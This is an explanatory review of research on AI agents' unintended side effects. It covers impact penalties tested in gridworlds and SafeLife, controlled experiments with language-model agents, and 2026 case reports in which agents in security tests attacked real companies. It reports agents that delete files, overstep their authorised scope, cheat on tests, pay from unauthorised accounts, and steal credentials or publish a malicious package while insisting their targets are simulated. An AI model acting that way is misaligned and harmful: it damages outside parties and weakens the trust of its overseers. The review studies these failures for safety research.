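*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the highest score the agent could still get on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could score 0.8 on each if it did nothing now. Breaking a vase would reduce the first score to 0 and leave the second unchanged. The measured change is the total change in the scores (0.8) divided by their total if the agent did nothing (1.6), which is 0.5.

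Surprisingly, random goals are useful. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. Broken factory equipment, for instance, makes it harder to do almost anything someone might want to do in the factory, including what the designer wanted but failed to specify.

AUP also penalises gains in ability, unlike the original form of relative reachability. This matters when somebody is about to switch the agent off. If only losses count, the agent is not penalised for disabling its off switch, because doing so keeps options it would otherwise have lost. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder improvements that people want.

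### The weight

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1.0 for taking a route that breaks a vase and 0.9 for taking a detour that changes nothing. The measured change on the first route is 0.5.

| Weight | Through the vase | Detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.9 | Breaks the vase |
| 0.4 | 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.9 | Takes the detour |

The robot switches to the detour at a weight of 0.2. A much larger weight can keep it from moving at all, because almost every useful action changes something. If the detour had a measured change of 0.05, any weight above 18 would make staying put the robot's best option.

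In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent never finished its task when the penalty weight was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue none of its auxiliary goals, so finishing counted as the largest possible loss. They suggest starting with a heavy weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. That is sensible if the first weight at which the agent works is also safe, which the method does not guarantee.

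One alternative is to rank the objectives instead of weighing them finely against each other. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a theoretical framework with five objectives, including a version of AUP, in which limits on impact take strict priority over the task.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife, 2017 to 2020

The main experiments on impact penalties are now of historical interest. They used small programs that learned by trial and error and had none of a language model's general knowledge.

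Many of these experiments took place in gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a suite in which the agent sees a reward for doing its task, while a hidden performance score also reflects whether it did the task safely. In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents there for 10,000 episodes, with 20 runs for each type of penalty. They scaled the hidden score so that 0 meant the unsafe route and 1 the safe one. Agents with no penalty scored 0, as did those penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored close to 1.

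Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five gridworlds. An agent passed if it achieved the best available outcome without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, undoing a rescue or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescue | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
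| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, baseline of never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with doing nothing at each step | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The table is weaker evidence for AUP over relative reachability than it looks. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the same baseline as AUP and penalised gains as well as losses. The agent in the last row also had a perfect model of its world, so it could work out the delayed effects of its actions. A version without a model failed the off-switch test.

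Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside a small grid. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test, with billions of possible states. Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread across the board. The side-effect score measures how much the final pattern of green cells differs from the one that would have formed without the agent. Agents with no penalty did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

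*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high, a goal unrelated to protecting green cells.

In the easiest building task, the penalised agent caused 27.8% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. With more green cells on the board, it caused 63% and also earned less reward. In a task of removing red cells, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. The penalty worked best in the most chaotic task, where new cells appeared at random. There the penalised agent caused 39% of the side effects of the agent with no penalty and earned 11% more reward.

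An agent with a simple penalty for any departure from the starting state did as well or better on side effects in the three static tasks, but earned less reward. In the chaotic task, it usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. The best penalty therefore depended on whether the world changed on its own, as it does in any live business system. Some results remain unexplained, such as AUP's poor performance with four or eight auxiliary goals, although more goals had helped in the earlier gridworlds.

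### What the simulators provided

These experiments show that an agent can avoid a harm nobody listed if it has a good model of its world and can practise in it safely. The agents in the gridworlds broke the same vase thousands of times while they learned, and the researchers reset the board each time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with AUP can still make damaging mistakes during training. An agent that learned like this on the clinics' storage would have destroyed the records long before the penalty changed its behaviour.

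Krakovna and colleagues also used the hidden score to choose each penalty's weight, trying eight and keeping the one that scored best. This was a fair way to compare the designs at their best, but a company cannot do it. If it could calculate the hidden score, it could use that score as the objective instead.

The designers of the simulations also decided which changes mattered. SafeLife's designers, for example, chose to count damage to green cells in its score. A general penalty discourages changes whether or not people mind them. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using human feedback to learn which states people value most, but this would bring back some of the work that the penalty was supposed to avoid.

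Finally, an agent in a gridworld can't mistake a vase for a crate, so none of these experiments tested how a penalty works when an agent is wrong about its surroundings. If the agent at the records company thought the volume was test storage, it would have calculated that almost no options were at risk, and even a heavy penalty would have made little difference.

### Penalties for language-model agents

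A language-model agent with a command line has no list of possible states, and nobody can calculate exactly what it could still achieve after each command. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly examined such agents' side effects in evaluations. Several papers from 2026 go beyond evaluation.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, put two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, into the 2017 gridworlds. He told them how the box moved but not that its final position mattered. The direct route earned a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while the detour earned 43 on both. Without further help, both models pushed the box into the corner in most episodes. When they received a bare warning after each dangerous step, they usually learned to take the detour within three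 rounds. A model that reflected only on its reward wrote the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction."

A language model's general knowledge of what people object to was evidently not enough here, partly because a box on a bare grid, unlike medical records, gives little hint that it matters. The warnings came from the hidden score and so depended on someone having already decided what was dangerous, which means they were not an impact penalty.

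The closest descendant of AUP is in Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. A panel of weaker models scores each action that a stronger model might take, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the panel's scores for a cautious alternative. The weight adjusts itself during use:

new weight = old weight + step size × (loss − target rate)

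With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 15%, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.085, and a step without a violation lowers it by 0.015. These changes cancel out when violations occur on 15% of steps.

Overman and Bayati tested this in a text adventure game with ethical choices, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the panel. The violation rate fell from 21.5% with no penalty to 12.7% with a target of 15%, and the reward stayed about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2%, but the agent lost over a quarter of its reward. In a separate coding test, the method also kept the rate of sabotaged code near its target, but the agent solved fewer tasks.

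This method solves much of the problem of choosing a weight, but it requires a harmless alternative at every step and prompt reports of any violation. It also raises the weight only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. It would not have helped the clinics, because the agent could delete their records only once.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, returned to listing forbidden actions. They trained a small language model on command-line tasks and penalised it whenever a program detected a destructive command, such as one that deletes a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The model did not become passive, but it solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about capable agents. In a separate test, training with a penalty but no reward for success reduced task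 success to zero in every run, much as an excessive penalty weight had stopped the SafeLife agents from moving. Li and Shi wrote their rules by hand and say that finding such rules automatically is an open problem. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, found that agents penalised for harming absent teams helped each other more safely but somewhat less often.

Other researchers have changed what they measure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change outside what the user authorised as collateral damage, however small. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes protecting a supervisor's ability to intervene in a group of agents, whereas AUP protects the options of a single agent.

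Like earlier work, *POLAR* (2026) focuses on reversibility, but it applies the idea outside the agent by scoring tool calls before they run. A call scores high if another tool can reverse it, lower if another tool can only partly make up for it, and zero if it permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system. The score depends on descriptions of the tools, not on the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, so a check like this could have stopped the deletion of the clinics' records even if the agent had mistaken them for test data. It would also block the deletion of actual test data that nobody needed, unless someone had specified that this was safe.

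## Controlled experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent takes instructions in plain English, so researchers can give it the same job twice and change only one sentence of the request or one feature of its surroundings. If the agent behaves differently, the change was a cause. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether harm comes from the agent or the set-up, though it often comes from both.

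### Harm without an attacker

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They set four conditions for calling a behaviour unintended. It must depart from what the user meant, including what the user left unsaid. It must arise from a harmless request in a harmless environment, which rules out prompt injection. It must be unsafe, for example by exposing private data or destroying files. It must also be deliberate, in the sense that the agent worked towards the harmful result, which rules out incompetence such as clicking Delete when trying to click Save.

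The study started from 66 everyday tasks in an existing benchmark. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and a small change of wording that would make the harm more likely. Other models checked that the new request sounded like one from a real user, had a harmless interpretation and did not ask for the harm. An agent then carried out the request. If nothing went wrong, a model revised the wording based on what the agent had done, and the agent tried again, up to ten times.

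One of the resulting requests asked an agent to prepare a project folder for production by cleaning up any "untracked files and build artifacts", and then to upload the changes. Version-control software keeps a history of the files that people have saved to it, and any other file is untracked. This project had no history yet, so every file in it was untracked. The agent recognised this but ran the clean-up anyway, permanently deleting the project's files, and then uploaded an empty set of changes. The literal wording of the request permitted the deletion, but nobody who wants a project ready for production wants it emptied. The agent should have stopped to ask when it recognised that every file was untracked.

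The table gives the share of starting scenarios in which the search found a harm.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (120 scenarios) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

About one in ten of Haiku's scenarios ended in harm that an automatic evaluator rated high or critical. People checked a sample of the harms the evaluator flagged and upheld 79.5% of them.

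The researchers kept rewording requests until something went wrong, so these results don't estimate how often agents cause harm in normal use. For Haiku and Operator, they kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording, which suggests that the new wording helped cause the harm. Some of the difference could still be due to chance. A task that causes harm 10% of the time has a 59% chance of five harmless runs, and a 65% chance of at least one harmful run out of ten.

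Jones and colleagues gave 117 of the successful requests to seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the requests led to harm in at least one of three runs, which luck cannot easily explain. Many of the requests that led to harm shared features such as a vague instruction to clean up, and the agents did not reliably take precautions such as preserving data or limiting changes to what the task needed.

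### Stated and unstated scope

Qu and colleagues tested whether stating the limits of a request keeps agents from overstepping their authority. They used pairs of requests that were identical except for a passage stating what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped its authority 17.1% of the time without the passage and never with it. Removing the passage raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model they compared across products.

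Yang and colleagues found that their agents proposed no out-of-scope actions once the requests included the missing rules. Under the original requests, 13 of 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes for Claude Code, 54 for OpenAI's Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. With the rules, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. It reached only 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished after trying to write to off-limits files.

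The content of the added text seems to matter more than its style. Yang and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Wang and co-authors, who clarified only what terms in the environment referred to. In that experiment, agents still changed the wrong thing in 40% to 49% of the runs in which they changed anything. *ScopeBench* (2026), a pilot study of agents under explicit prohibitions, compared a short casual message with a formal document listing what was in and out of scope, and found no significant difference in violations.

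The same agents took part with and without the rules, so the missing rules were a cause of the overstepping. But the agents could evidently stay within limits once they knew them, and they had not asked what the limits were.

Permissions also matter. Qu and colleagues found that three products with permissive settings overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. The products also differ in their tools and built-in instructions, so this comparison isolates the effect of permissions less well than the paired requests do. Changing the model within one product also moved the rate by as much as 15.9 points.

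### Feedback and errors

The agent at the records company searched for a key only after it found that it lacked permission to empty the volume. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a Berkeley dissertation, examined how an agent's responses to such feedback can build up. Each action changes the world, the changed world becomes part of the agent's next input, and the agent gets another chance to do better. Marklund and colleagues left open the question of when a model that has stopped learning still behaves like an optimiser. In Pan's experiments, repeating this loop was enough to produce that behaviour.

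Pan calls the harmful version "in-context reward hacking" and defines it by two conditions:

*R*(start) < *R*(end) and *S*(start) < *S*(end)

Here *R* is the score on the stated objective and *S* is the amount of harmful side effects. Despite the name, the agent can do damage while improving its score without cheating.

The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Claude 3, so they are now of historical interest. In one, GPT-4 wrote a tweet about a news story and then repeatedly tried to make it more engaging, while another model judged which version was better. Averaged over 100 stories, the tweets became more engaging and more toxic. The first version of a tweet about a deadly crowd crush in South Korea was a sombre report, and the last warned readers that their own city could be next. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxicity weakened the effect but did not remove it. The effect was stronger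 in larger versions of Claude 3. Pan attributes this to larger models being better at following instructions, which makes them more likely to exploit what an instruction leaves out.

Another experiment used 144 simulated tasks in which tools sometimes returned errors. When an agent found too little money in an account to make a payment, it looked for other accounts and paid from one the user had not authorised. Violations became more severe after each further error, though this might only be because agents do riskier things late in a task. Pan also varied the chance of an error while keeping the tasks the same, and GPT-3.5 committed more violations when errors were more common. A weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4 both simulated the tools and graded the violations.

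### Tasks with no permitted solution

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested what agents do when an error they can never get past makes a task impossible by permitted means. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud computing budget is about to run out. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

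Each task had eight versions, which varied features such as whether the rules forbade the shortcut, whether anyone was watching and how much was at stake. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official procedure while leaving the prohibition in place raised the rate the most, by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

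Each version had 210 runs, so the blocked procedure accounted for about 33 additional shortcuts, and the environment was clearly a cause of these. But the whole experiment produced only 86 shortcuts, so agents took no shortcut in at least 124 of the 210 blocked runs. Two Gemini models produced about two-thirds of all the shortcuts. Some models are therefore much more likely than others to take a shortcut when the procedure is blocked.

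*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that impossible tasks are useful for research because any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut. It also mentions a real incident in which agents had tasks that their configuration made impossible. A fair test should give the agent an acceptable way to stop. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, every correct program fails one faulty test. The instructions forbid changing or bypassing tests and tell the agent to write "ABORT" if it cannot do the task as specified. An agent that cheats under those instructions cannot plausibly have thought it had no alternative.

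Other prompts are less clear. *CheatBench* (2026) revisited the chess experiments in which models exploited their environment to register a win. The original prompt asked the agent to beat the best chess algorithms available, which it could hardly do by playing legally. When the researchers instead asked it to demonstrate its chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. Much of the cheating that people had attributed to the models themselves therefore depended on one sentence of the prompt.

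Telling agents "Don't cheat!" also reduced cheating in *CheatBench* but did not end it, whereas Yang and colleagues' written rules ended out-of-scope changes. One likely reason is that the written rules supplied missing information about the tasks, and agents could finish those tasks while following the rules. "Don't cheat!" adds little information and gives an agent with an impossible task no way to succeed.

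### Gaps between a task and its implementation

Evaluators have good reason to get their test environments right, but they also make mistakes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its own tests for cheating. It distinguishes between finding a solution the model was not supposed to see and exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark and 0.1% from a coding benchmark.

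CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) openly describes the evaluator's share in this. The cybersecurity benchmark's instructions never told models not to look up the answers online. Another test's instructions barred models from looking up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although the staff thought it reasonable to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. A model that followed this rule strictly would have looked less capable than one that ignored it. CAISI also discovered that it had been running the coding benchmark with internet access while others ran it without, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow it.

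The centre rewrote its rules, took its coding tests offline and limited which sites agents could reach in cybersecurity tests. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from its automatic log reviewer. Ambiguous instructions make it hard for agents to avoid violations and for evaluators to decide what counts as one.

NIST's account does not restrict cheating to breaches of explicit rules or establish what a model understood. That approach is sensible for correcting test scores, but the resulting count of cheating can include agents that did not know they were doing anything wrong. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise applies the label without assuming an intent to deceive. When the institute asked models about their cheating, they often described it as allowed, and some may have misunderstood the rules. In the starkest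 case, an agent tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems during a test that the institute had accidentally misconfigured, making it impossible to solve.

### Systematic and erratic failures

These experiments do not clearly show that more capable models misbehave more often. NIST cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible versions of common benchmarks. AISI found no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests and concluded that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. In Jones and colleagues' transfer test, the EvoCUA agents caused harm less often than Operator and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, although the EvoCUA agents performed about as well or better on the underlying benchmark.

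Capability might instead change the kind of failure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent should delete 10 gigabytes of old files. If it always deletes 14, its squared error is 16, and all of that is bias. If it deletes 6 on half its attempts and 14 on the others, its squared error is again 16, but its average is correct, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the agent that always deletes 14 and 1 for the erratic agent. Their experiments use versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice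 questions and code.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions and software repairs, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance accounted for a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. This was also true between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but their failures on the hardest questions were just as erratic or somewhat more so. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser step by step. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, as if they learned what to aim for sooner than how to pursue it steadily.

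Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Random errors accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them. Averaging many answers to a question reduces variance, but an agent that has deleted a storage volume cannot average that action with other attempts. This pattern resembles Perrow's account of accidents, with the agent as one more source of small failures.

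The prediction does not extend to tasks with flawed objectives. The tasks tested had well-defined right answers and, in the researchers' view, no meaningful flaw in the objective. The researchers worry that where the objective is flawed, the flaw will come to account for most of the error as models improve. Their results are therefore compatible with the theorems about incomplete objectives, which concern that case.

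In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong soon after the paper, RobertM objects that the paper measures incoherence as the share of error due to variance, which does not show how large the error is. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent even if it almost never failed. RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best and cannot support forecasts about far more capable systems. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, apologised for a sloppy accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He said that incoherence has a complex relationship with model size but a very robust one with task length, and that the paper is about what failures look like, not how often they happen.

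Even the result on length may come from the questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that, for many questions, long chains of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than short ones. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

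The correlation between length and erratic failure looks solid, but its cause and its relevance to future systems remain unsettled. It already matters to investigators, because the agent at the records company might well leave the volume alone if they gave it the same request again, and that would not prove the set-up had been safe. Some failures do recur, however, and the requests Jones and colleagues transferred between agents often caused failures in models from different developers. This suggests that vague wording leads many agents to fail in similar ways.

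### Provoked failures, small samples and suspected tests

The rates in these experiments depend heavily on how researchers chose the tasks. *SNARE* (2026), for example, adapted its scenarios to provoke overstepping, and agents overstepped on about one in five harmless requests. The studies below count different things, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Source | Choice of tasks | Rate |
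|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Up to ten rewordings in search of a harm | 61% to 87% of scenarios |
| *SNARE* | Scenarios adapted to provoke overstepping | 19.5% of tasks |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Fixed dilemmas, most with a working official procedure | 5.1% of runs |
| CAISI | Standard benchmarks, counting only successful cheating | At least 0.1% to 0.3% of logs |

A study's overall rate of misbehavior is a poor guide to how often an operator's agent will misbehave. Comparisons within the study are more reliable because the results being compared come from the same artificial tasks.

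Many samples are also small. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each model only three times on each version of a task, and three of their seven tasks produced 85% of the shortcuts. *The Troy Moment* (2026), which compares how agents handle impossible software repairs under different instructions and tools, bases its main claims on seven tasks. With so few tasks, a single oddly designed one can change the result.

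Finally, agents may suspect that they are being tested, and if this makes them behave better, experiments will understate the risk. *CheatBench* did not find a lower rate of cheating in runs where agents voiced this suspicion, but agents can suspect a test without saying so. Suspicion could also make agents more reckless, because they have less reason to be careful in an environment they believe is fake.

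## Case reports: security tests that reached the real internet

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents taking security tests had acted against real companies and people. Several of the agents had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. Case reports can't establish how often such harm occurs, because investigators write them only after something has gone wrong. But an agent's log is more complete than most accident records. Investigators can also restart the agent from a chosen point with one fact changed, which gives them some of the advantages of a controlled experiment.

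### How a capture-the-flag test works

All the incidents happened during capture-the-flag tests, in which an evaluator sets up a simulated computer network and hides secret data, the flag, on one of its machines. The agent has to break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method it can find. Before releasing a model, developers use these tests to learn how much it could help a criminal. They switch off the filters that block hacking in the public version so they can measure the most the model can do.

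The objective in these tests favours persistent attacks on computers, which are harmless only if the computers belong to the test. Evaluators also fill their networks with realistic details, because a crude imitation would be a poor guide to what a model could do to a real company. These details make it harder for an agent to tell when it has strayed outside the test.

### Four incidents with one evaluator

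On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It began investigating after OpenAI reported that agents in an OpenAI test had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found six that had harmed outsiders and grouped them into three incidents.

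All six involved test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed until the review.

The most serious harm came from four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application. In the run investigators studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. Across the four runs, the agents took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. One agent downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account.

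Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package for its fictional target to install. It put the package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely scan new packages. One firm's system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database.

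In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model was supposed to attack a machine, but the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems.

A follow-up assessment in September added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. The agent identified the task as now impossible and tried to abort it, but a misconfiguration had disabled the abort command. It tried to quit seven more times. It also got into an outside party's machine and read personal information about one person. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

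These totals don't establish a failure rate. Most runs gave the agent no similar reason to look beyond its target, and nobody has published how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection.

### Responses to evidence that the targets were real

Anthropic's July report compared what the three models did after seeing signs that they had left the simulation. Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in all four runs that the company was real, but it did not stop in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

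Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was not on the real internet. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued some genuine security certificates, and it took the systems' date, 2026, as a sign that the systems were staged. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted characters.

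The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it noticed that the system it had entered belonged to a company with no connection to the exercise. Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that it had not run a controlled comparison.

The warning is justified, since the models had different tasks and saw different evidence. Opus 4.7's victim shared a name with its assigned target, so Opus 4.7 had some reason to think the site was part of the test, while the research model's victim had no such link. Mythos 5 and the research model also had only one run each, so either might have acted differently on another attempt.

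Anthropic later tested how often the research model would stop by restarting it from the moment it recognised the company and letting it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of these replays. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions depended heavily on one another, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but the one run in which the model stopped was evidently lucky.

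For a better comparison, Anthropic placed nine models at the same chosen points in the logs and sampled what each would do next. Just before the decision to publish the package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 always. But at the point where the research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the much older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Newer models did better on the whole, but the ranking changed with the situation. A weakness of the method is that each model had to continue from a log of another model's actions.

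### Belief in a simulation

In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to a "false belief" that everything the agents could reach was part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. An agent can write that its surroundings are fake without that affecting what it does. Investigators can test for this by changing the evidence about whether the surroundings are real and seeing whether the agent's actions change.

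| Agent | Change to the log | Result in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | Stopped in 0%, down from 5.5% |
| Research model | Reasoning that began by stating that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |
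| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | Acted against the site in 67%, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | Acted against the site in 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note to the agent that access was prohibited | Acted against the site in 0% |

When investigators interrupted Opus 4.7 to ask whether the company was a real business, it answered yes 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it wrongly answered that it had authority to enter the site. When they asked who had granted that authority, it always answered that nobody had. It had rarely raised that question during the attack.

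The research model's case comes closest to an honest mistake about where it was. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before concluding that it was in a sealed copy, but it did not weigh the evidence fairly. Separate copies of the model, shown each observation on its own, judged 66% of the observations to be signs of a real system. The agent had judged only 31% that way during the test. When the investigators gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of finding its target gone, so having no way to end the task probably contributed to the attack.

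Mythos 5 is the hardest case. Copies of it judged 79% of the observations to be signs of a real system, but the agent had clearly labelled only about 1% that way while working. At the point where it committed to publishing the package, it wrote that the internet might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when extra signs of reality were added. It acted outside the test in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Its stated belief had little effect on what it did until the evidence was unmistakable, and even then it looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of replays.

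Its answers to questions were also inconsistent. It admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its operators would not read the reply. When investigators asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it insisted that nothing was real in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew the environment was real. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words found a hint that it was real in 44 of 234 actions where the agent had called it simulated. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

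A simpler explanation is that the agent tends to continue what it is already doing. A reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when the agent took three turns between the reminder and that action. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two models it studied in depth. An instruction at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore have much less effect than its author expects.

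### The evaluator's explanation

The name collision also affected OpenAI's models. On July 29, Irregular told the company that its models had attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Their prompt also stated that they had no internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), its model exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Because models from two developers made the same mistake in the same environment, the environment was probably part of the cause.

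In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepts that internet access was open unintentionally and says it has fixed the problem. It says that it typically runs thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Monitoring was difficult because an agent in a hacking test looks suspicious even when it is doing what it should.

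Irregular does not believe the case reveals anything notable about any particular model. It points out that the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. The weak protection explains why the attacks succeeded, but not why some agents attempted them when most runs stayed inside the simulation. In Anthropic's replays, models placed in the same position behaved very differently.

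Irregular's explanation of the shared name also omits when the domain was registered. Irregular writes that it normally checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real company or website, and that its initial review missed a little-known domain. If the domain already existed when Irregular built the test, the check was careless. But Irregular also recommends repeating such checks because people keep registering new domains. That may only be general advice, but if somebody registered this domain after the test was built, the initial review could not have missed it, and Irregular's mistake was failing to repeat the check.

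The two companies' accounts differ on other points. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular writes that the agent's instructions in the name-collision test included the target's internal addresses. Anthropic writes that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the agent could search. Both statements could be true, since giving an agent the target's addresses doesn't forbid it from going elsewhere. A human tester would probably have understood the addresses to imply a limit, but the agents sometimes did not.

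Neither version of the naming error explains why the machines had an open internet connection. Either company could have found the connection by testing for it before the runs began. Anthropic acknowledged this and added that both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

### A test with deliberate internet access

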